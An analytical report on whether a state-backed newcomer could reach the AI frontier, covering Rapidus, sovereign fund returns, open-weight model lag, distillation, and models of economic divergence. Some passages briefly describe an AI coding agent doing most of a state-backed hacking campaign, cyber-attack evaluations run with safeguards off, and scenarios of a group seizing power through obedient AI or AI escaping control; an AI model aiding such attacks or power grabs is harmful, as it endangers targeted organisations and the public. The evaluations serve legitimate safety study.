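Japan's best processor factories were making 40-nanometre chips when eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022. Rapidus wants to go straight to 2 nanometres, using technology from IBM. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) puts state support since fiscal 2022 at up to ¥2.45 trillion, or about $15 billion. The state had also bought ¥250 billion of shares by then or soon after, according to Argus Media. Private investors have been much more careful, putting in about ¥168 billion in a funding round that Rapidus (2026) announced in March. Argus Media reports that the company wants around ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and still more in other private finance.

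Rapidus had working transistors in July 2025, but a processor also needs SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. SRAM has hundreds of millions of nearly identical cells, so small manufacturing defects soon show up in it. Rapidus was supposed to produce working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026 and has not managed it, according to Bloomberg's sources. TSMC had over half of its 2-nanometre SRAM test chips working in April 2023, more than two years before it started mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. Rapidus stands by its plan to start mass production by March 2028 but won't discuss the technical details, according to UDN's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*.

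Rapidus also needs customers. In July, James (2026) counted 60 potential customers in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, but none had committed to a large order. In an October Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times as *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), an executive at one potential customer explained the reluctance by saying that his company could not simply return to TSMC if Rapidus failed. Others may take the risk, because TSMC has more demand than it can meet and puts small orders last. A frontier AI laboratory would find it easier to win customers, since a business can try a new model for an afternoon and switch back.

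China has spent far more than Japan. Its national chip funds raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in all. The money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, including the tobacco monopoly. The funds bought stakes in dozens of companies rather than trying to build one champion. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who managed the money, including the president of the main fund.

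The results are mixed. YMTC, a memory company that the first fund helped to set up in 2016, was selling flash memory as advanced as its foreign competitors' by 2022. The processor maker SMIC was about four years behind TSMC in 2015 and about five years behind in 2023, when it made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei. Making that chip without EUV machines was still quite an achievement. The American restrictions that kept those machines from SMIC also helped it by forcing Huawei and other Chinese companies to buy at home, a captive market that a Gulf laboratory would not have.

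### What sovereign funds usually earn

Sovereign wealth funds mostly buy shares in companies that other people run, so there is much more evidence about their returns than about their ability to build anything. Cumming and Monteiro, in *Sovereign wealth fund investment in venture capital, private equity*, compared 7,314 private investment funds in 52 countries from 1995 to 2020. The 538 funds with money from sovereign wealth funds earned an average of 10.5 per cent a year, while the others earned 13.1 per cent. The shortfall was worst in venture capital, which backs young companies. Even compared with similar funds that had no sovereign money, venture capital funds that had it returned 4.9 percentage points less a year.

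The supposed advantage of these investors is patience. The Wilson Center's *Building a US Sovereign Fund* argues that public money can support projects that are too risky or too slow for private investors, as long as politicians do not interfere. Cumming and Monteiro found that sovereign investors did wait longer, but earned lower returns. Their private funds took 11.1 years on average to pay out, compared with 10.3 years for the others.

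Cumming and Monteiro suspect political aims, and say the problem is worse at strategic funds than at funds that simply save. This part of their argument is weaker, because they could not observe the investors' motives and the average returns of the two kinds of fund did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Sovereign wealth funds may instead have had to settle for worse venture capital managers, because the best ones often have no room for new investors.

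The funds have not done well with listed companies either. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment Patterns and Performance* reports that a company's share price typically rose about 1 per cent more than expected when a sovereign wealth fund bought in. But over the next two years, most of the companies did worse than comparable investments, by an average of up to 6 per cent. Investors apparently expected the new owner to help more than it did, or the funds bought when prices were already high.

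Bill Megginson of the University of Oklahoma, who has reviewed the research, disagrees about motives and thinks the funds want high returns rather than political influence, according to Research Features. That may describe the past better than the present. According to DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*, researchers at IE University in Spain find that governments increasingly use the funds to carry out national strategies, especially in AI and chips, and that the funds are making fewer but larger deals.

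The funds' direct investments are also going to fewer countries. IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each country's share, which equals 1/*n* when *n* countries have equal shares. The index rose from 0.110 in 2021 to 0.192 in 2025, equivalent to going from about nine countries with equal shares to about five. Investing in a frontier laboratory would concentrate a fund's money much more. If the fund put half its money in the laboratory, that holding alone would add 0.25 to an index calculated across its companies, however widely it spread the rest.

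None of these studies covers the recent stakes in AI companies, which have made MGX and GIC a lot of money. The studies give a reason to doubt that state investors are generally good at choosing risky technology companies. They provide much less evidence about whether a state could hire good people and let them run a laboratory.

### What would be different in AI

Experienced people ran TSMC and Airbus, but also GlobalFoundries and Rapidus, so experience alone does not explain the two successes. Starting close to the leader does not explain them either, since GlobalFoundries started closer than TSMC did. TSMC benefited most from being able to sell second-best products at a profit and use the money to improve. Airbus could not do that at first, but its governments kept funding it until it could.

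An AI laboratory would find this harder, because a frontier model loses most of its advantage within months. TSMC still sells chips made with processes it introduced more than ten years ago, and airlines were still ordering versions of the A320 more than thirty years after it entered service. Patience is therefore worth less in AI than in aircraft or chips, unless the owner will also pay for one new model after another. But the owner would not have to wait thirty years to find out whether the laboratory can compete, since xAI reached first place in 28 months.

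A failed AI laboratory would also leave its investors with less than a failed chipmaker would. After GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, its factories went on making chips for phones and cars, and investors still valued the company at about $25 billion. A failed laboratory could rent out its data centres, but the chips in them would lose value quickly and its best researchers could leave within weeks. A chip factory's staff can leave too, but much of what they know is useful only with the right machines.

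The remaining problem is deciding when to stop. In the Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, a Japanese official said nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded, and that "no one will be able to take responsibility" if it had not. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is the classic case of a state project that went on too long. Britain wanted to cancel it in 1964, but its treaty with France had no exit clause, and the two countries built 20 aircraft that almost no airline wanted. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, let GlobalFoundries' managers stop when the numbers looked bad.

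This is a problem for Leicht's plan, which would deliberately make it hard for members to withdraw their money. That would protect the laboratory from American pressure and impatient finance ministers, but it would also keep funding the laboratory if it were failing. The members could agree in advance to close it if, say, its second major model were still more than six months behind the frontier. AI advances fast enough that they would know within a few years, though they would still have to act on the result.

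## How fast frontier methods spread to rivals

Getting to within about six months of the frontier is easy, because Chinese developers publish models that are about that good. A state-backed newcomer could start with one of these and try to close the remaining gap through its own research. But if it ever took the lead, a short lag would also help its rivals catch up. The newcomer's chance of reaching the frontier and the value of leading therefore both depend on how long the lag is.

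### Measuring the lag

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used the index that combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available and then found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

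Four months is probably too low an estimate of the lag, because "not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

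Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 from the previous August but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in November. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and such a lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

Even when the lag is short, the gap in performance can be large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

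The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses unpublished tests, which developers cannot train for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as the best American models on advanced high-school mathematics. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had claimed that its model was roughly as good at coding as Anthropic's recent Opus models, but CAISI found it significantly worse than an older Opus model on this test. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

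*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability. It covers 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, but on the networks it only got as far as one almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities and doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

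Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking found in October was for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Even counting back from October, that lag puts GLM-5.3 only at the frontier's level of about April, so it is not clear that any open model has repeated those jumps.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
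| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, from photographs | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 |

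Rivals' lag shows no clear trend. It grew slightly in general ability on Epoch AI's measure but shrank in hacking on AISI's. All the figures fit Abiri's argument that leads in AI last for months rather than years, at least for models on public sale.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked very close to the best American models when it came out on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned the same day that early tests and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability in real work.

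A week later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 managed it on none.

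In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Small differences in reliability at each step could explain why Kimi K3 completed the whole attack much less often than the best closed models. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 93 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, as Kimi K3 did, and one that succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about two in three, as the best closed models did. The same arithmetic applies to any long task, including the experiments a laboratory would want its agents to run.

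The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kimi K3, because the institutes switched off safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using the American models this way. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also based on a single test, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

### What the tests miss

Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Measuring the lag between releases also leaves out the time the leader spent using its model privately. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it six months after the release, the follower is nine months behind.

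But followers may have gained more ground in practical usefulness than the tests suggest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Followers' models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

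The leaders follow each other much more closely. On Epoch AI's scores, Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. Three of these four changes were by margins of about one point, and the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide, so some of the changes may be noise. Still, no company held a large lead. Every company that took first place was American, so the United States kept the lead each time it changed hands.

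### How know-how gets out

Rivals used to learn frontier methods mainly from published research. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. The leading American companies now publish much less about their methods, so papers are becoming a less useful source for rivals, although Chinese developers still explain a good deal about theirs.

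Rivals can also learn from a product when its maker keeps the method behind it secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. The release showed rivals that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a capable open reasoning model four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas open developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Rivals can keep learning this way for as long as companies sell their best models.

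Staff who change companies probably spread less knowledge of frontier methods than they used to because, as Leicht argues, laboratories divide up the work and AI agents do more of it. Anthropic's stock market listing could temporarily increase that spread, because researchers who can sell their shares are freer to leave. But most of those who left would probably join or start another American company, which would not help a newcomer in the Gulf.

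Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error in developing a model. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to attempt a hard task many times before it finds a solution worth learning from. A follower can get the solution from a stronger model and train on it. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3.

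Copying Fable probably cannot explain much of Kimi K3's ability. Fable was on sale for about three days in June, before the US order, and for about two weeks in July before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot would have had little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. It may have copied older Claude models for longer.

The Decoder suggests that copying would explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and would leave few such answers to copy. That is plausible for Kimi K3 but does not fit Chinese models in general, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

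Anthropic and its competitors can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and blocking some kinds of questions, but they cannot stop it completely while they sell answers to millions of people.

Frontier methods spread most widely through open-weight models, and they did so increasingly for most of 2026. But running a model is much easier than training the next one. AISI points out that a developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. A government could still make future releases rarer. American AI companies have been lobbying Washington against open-weight models, which a source quoted by Axios takes as a sign that they are worried. So far, the White House's voluntary model-review scheme reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

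The companies could also stop publishing their models. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service.

Theft is the hardest channel to judge, because a state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep it secret. The file is easy to move. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would immediately have the leader's current model, but not the methods for building the next one.

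AI is reducing the human work that spying requires. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The leading AI companies have good reason to improve their defences in response, and it is not clear whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

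### Whether the lag will grow

So far, followers have been able to buy, query and imitate the leaders' best models. Leicht expects this to end as laboratories keep their best models for their own research and the models do more of that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the extreme version, an "intelligence explosion", in which each advance in AI speeds up the next.

Faster research widens the gap in ability, but it increases the lag in months only if the follower cannot get the same help. Suppose the leader works at double speed from now on, while a follower six months behind continues at the old speed. The follower would be nine months behind after one year and fifteen months behind after two.

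The evidence that this has begun comes mostly from the leaders. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The increase is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index does not measure how fast the work gets done.

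Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work for the pace to double, and 90 per cent for it to rise tenfold. Even then, experiments would have to wait for chips. But this calculation leaves out any useful experiments agents may run that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

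The most recent scores are harder to reconcile with a steady pace. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. By November it had reached about 174, according to Parekh's newsletter, or about 26 points a year since April. Seven months is too short to establish a trend, and Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in. Some of the increase may also come from companies releasing abilities they had withheld. If the faster pace continues into 2027, it will be much better evidence of a feedback loop than the share of work that Claude leads. It still would not prove that AI was the cause, because the companies have also been buying far more chips.

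Even a laboratory with a powerful private model has a reason to sell it, because most of the leaders need customers to pay for their research. A company that had held back during November's run of releases would have lost business to competitors. This competition keeps good models within followers' reach. The US government could end it by paying the laboratories to keep their best models off the market, or by ordering them to, as it in effect did to Anthropic for nineteen days in June.

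## Whether an economic lead would compound

For centuries most economies grew at about the same slow rate. Then a few countries industrialised and pulled away from the rest, in what historians call the Great Divergence. In the January 2026 White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the president's economic advisers ask whether AI will bring a second divergence. They call AI's future impact uncertain and stick to what they can already measure, such as investment and adoption.

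Tom Davidson and Tobias Sytsma have each modelled how a second divergence could happen. Their equations show the conditions needed for a lead of a few months in AI to become a permanent lead in wealth.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson starts from how economies grow now. American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio will hold if both keep growing at the same percentage rate.

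AGI could change that by letting a country turn output into labour. Today a rich economy can build more machines, but it can't build more people to run them. If AI did the mental work and robots did the physical work, a country could spend this year's output on more of both and produce more next year. That alone would give fast but steady growth. If some of the new labour also did research, productivity would rise too, and growth would keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

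Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.5. At first they grow by 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
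|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

For fifty years little seems to happen, and most of the divergence comes in the last decade. The formula gives an infinite output in year 100, so it must stop being true before then. The smaller economy follows the same path exactly a century later. That delay stays fixed, but the gap in output it produces widens as growth accelerates.

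The equation does not describe the past hundred years, when large economies did not generally grow faster than small ones. Davidson's argument depends on AGI making the equation true and on growth becoming very fast, with output doubling every couple of years. Countries have recently taken about thirty years to double their output. He finds it plausible that an economy at the limits of technology could double in weeks.

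### Half of the world's output

The first difficulty Davidson raises is that countries that trade freely with each other grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded among itself, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

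Davidson thinks the United States could get there. He points out that Britain's share of world output once rose eightfold. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same rise would take China's share from 20 per cent to 67. But the British figure covers 1500 to 1900, which includes more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Britain also began with only 1 per cent of world output, and a share that small has much more room to grow than one that is already a quarter.

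A bloc of the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia could start above half, since Davidson's round figures for them add up to 50.5 per cent. If any of the United States' five partners left, the rest would fall below half unless they recruited another member, such as South Korea.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms of trade.

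This example assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up the same size. A country that was far ahead in AI but imported its chips and machine tools could easily lose the larger share.

### Whether a leader could stop the copying

Davidson is most worried by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. A leader could keep its discoveries secret, but anyone who bought one of its robots could take it apart. The government would therefore also have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. That would make the country poorer in the short run and shrink the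 world economy, but the country would have a larger share of it.

Davidson gives another reason to expect technology to spread. AI would supply mental work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would therefore earn a lot by having their AI direct the workers in, say, a German factory that makes robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. If several American AI companies competed for the contract, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit. On this account, a country with capital and industry could do well without its own frontier model, as long as someone sold it access to one.

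The leader could stay ahead of foreign companies that copied its technology by advancing quickly, unless they had AI nearly as good as its own. If its technology advanced a hundred times faster than technology does today, a company that took a year to copy a machine would end up with one that was out of date by the equivalent of a century of progress at today's pace.

Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make the necessary effort. Its companies want foreign customers, and many Americans would dislike making friendly democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. He can still imagine it happening if the United States and its allies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

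His last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

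He is rather unsure whether even a bloc with more than half of world output could block copying well enough. If it did, its lead still might not last, because it would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. He thinks a country could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Nobody has evidence on how such a scramble would go. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its advantage but not increase it.

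### The same sums for a small, rich country

Forethought applies the eightfold rise only to the United States and China. Saudi Arabia produces about 1 per cent of world output. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's from 1:99 to 8:99, and its share to about 7.5 per cent. The six Gulf monarchies together produce roughly 2 per cent, and the same rise would take their share to 14 per cent. To produce half of world output, Saudi Arabia would have to grow 99-fold relative to the rest of the world.

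The EU, Canada and Australia, the likely founders of Leicht's coalition, start with about 18.5 per cent on Davidson's figures. The same eightfold rise would give them about 64 per cent. So on this very generous assumption, a coalition could exceed 50 per cent, but a Gulf state could not.

A small country might have a better chance of dominance through a company it owned. Davidson considers whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could refuse sales that would help rivals copy it. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then have to build more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

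The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. Davidson supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of it, which can build copies of itself. If this capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. He would bet against monthly doubling right after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year. He later added that the company's AI would be much better by the time it mattered, which makes fast doubling more plausible.

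The largest Gulf funds could supply the first $1 trillion. But even if that doubled every year and the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. It would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and rivals currently match a frontier model within months.

### Three gaps that feed each other

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) considers slower ways to pull ahead. He models two blocs, gives one a temporary head start in AI, and asks whether the gap between them closes or widens once the head start ends.

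He follows the gaps in technology (x), in how widely each economy uses AI (z), and in hardware such as chips, data centres and power supply (h). He measures them as logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. After the head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

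change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if that is positive)

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, as the follower copies the technology or builds its own data centres. At −0.15, for example, a technology gap would halve in a little under five years. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ is how much improvements in AI increase its use. τ is a brake that applies when the leader wants to run more AI than its chips allow. In the last line, y is the gap in income per person, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into more hardware.

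When there are enough chips, the hardware terms drop out. If λx and λz are both negative, the gap widens when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Wider use improves the technology, which leads to still wider use. If this loop widens the gap faster than copying narrows it, the leader pulls away permanently. Sytsma calls this a flywheel and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because it doesn't require any AI to improve itself.

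How fast the gap widens matters more than whether it widens at all. If λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.20, the right-hand side is 0.03. This example also assumes that β and ρ are equal.

| β and ρ | β × ρ | What happens to the log gap | Time for the leader to go from twice to 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Halves about every 10 years | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | Doubles about every 26 years | About 71 years |
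| 0.5 | 0.25 | Doubles about every 2 years | About 6 years |

Each time the gap in log income doubles, the income ratio squares, so a leader that starts out twice as rich as the follower becomes four times as rich and then sixteen times. With β and ρ at 0.2, the leader technically has a decisive economic advantage, but going from twice to four times the follower's income takes a generation, which would give the follower time to change a great deal, including its government. With both at 0.5, the follower would have a few years.

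Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1. His range for copying is easier to question. The fastest rate he allows is a λx of −0.30, which halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. AI models lag one another by months, although his variable covers the technology of a whole economy, not only its AI. If a technology gap halved every six months, λx would be about −1.4. With λz still at −0.20, β and ρ would each have to be above 0.53 for the gap to widen, so fast copying makes divergence less likely, but strong enough feedback could still cause it.

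### Profits that buy more chips

A shortage of chips might seem to protect the follower, because the leader can't use all the AI it would like. But chips cost money, and the leader has more of it. It can spend its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn from that and get richer again. When chips are the limit, the gap widens if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma varies μ from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to extra spending on AI hardware of 0.3 to 10 per cent of output a year. The low end is close to recent world spending on cloud computing, and the high end is comparable to spending in a wartime mobilisation.

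If λx is −0.15, λh is −0.20, μ is 0.05 and β is 0.5, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0225, so the gap widens. But its logarithm takes about 85 years to double, so nobody would notice for decades. With β and μ at the top of their ranges, the logarithm doubles in less than four years.

In these equations, the follower falls behind because its income can't pay for enough chips. A country with a large sovereign wealth fund could pay for them from its savings instead. Leicht's budget would take Saudi Arabia just beyond Sytsma's wartime maximum, but the largest Gulf funds could pay it for several years. That would delay the widening of the gap, provided somebody agreed to sell them the chips. After that, the country would have to rely on its income again, and if the loop was still running, the gap would start widening again.

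### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responds to higher productivity immediately or gradually. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
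| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap between leader and follower reached a hundredfold in 51 per cent of all runs. Reaching that gap from equality in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In another 28 per cent of runs, the gap widened more slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. In the remaining 21 per cent, the two sides moved back towards equality. A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the sides converged.

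These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He lets λx run from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five eighths of the runs. When λx is positive, a lead in technology is self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gap always widens. The range for λx alone therefore guarantees that well over half of the runs diverge.

By contrast, of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, 1,942 had a positive λx. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative λx, and only 82 of them, or about 5 per cent, reached that gap. Reinvestment in hardware caused the gap in 80 of those 82 runs. The flywheel of use and learning produced it alone in only two, largely because the leader usually ran short of chips first.

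The simulations suggest that an extreme economic lead depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research and how much of the benefit stays with the leader. The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate of the combined effect. Sytsma starts from software that doubles the useful output of a chip every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would be four times as fast, adding three times the original rate of progress. He also assumes that half of the extra progress would matter to the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of that as an advantage after rivals copied the rest. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounds down. The quarter is a guess, and if only a twentieth lasted, the result would be about 0.1. The technology gap alone would then take seven years to double instead of less than a year and a half.

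The range for β and ρ is also generous. Even if technology and its use spread to the follower as fast as Sytsma allows, values of β and ρ drawn at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy the flywheel condition about 65 per cent of the time.

The model also measures income per person, which overstates the economic weight of small countries. If Saudi Arabia's income per person were 100 times everyone else's, it would still produce only about 30 per cent of world output, because it has so few people. That share would not meet Davidson's condition for outgrowing the rest of the world.

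### What a follower could still do

Sytsma then reruns the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower respond when the leader's income is five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains to slow both improvements in its AI and growth in the AI's use. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the leader's sales in other countries through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

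| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. A leader whose AI improves itself is much less vulnerable to a hardware shortage than one that depends on buying ever more hardware. In the runs with an intelligence explosion, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Strong denial works in about a quarter of these runs if the follower acts well before the fivefold gap, roughly twice as often as when it acts later.

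Sytsma's conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully seems too strong for the runs without an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial triples the success rate of weak denial begun at the same time, and a follower using strong denial does about as well acting somewhat later as acting early.

Only a follower that controls something the leader needs can carry out a denial policy. Leicht's coalition could withhold ASML's machines, but a Gulf monarchy's money would not help, because these policies work by slowing the leader down. Whether the follower could speed itself up by building a laboratory is a separate question.

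### What both models take for granted

Davidson and Sytsma both assume that AI can do all human work, including physical work. Sytsma lets each AI worker be as productive as one person or as many as sixteen people. He gets sixteen because a machine can work about four times as many hours a week as a person and, he supposes, might also be four times as efficient.

If some tasks still require people, additional AI contributes less and less until people do those tasks. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that this limit weakens the feedback while human work still matters, but does not rule out a decisive advantage. He also assumes that AI never escapes its owners' control and that companies can deploy it reliably. Both assumptions are optimistic for systems that can do everything people can.

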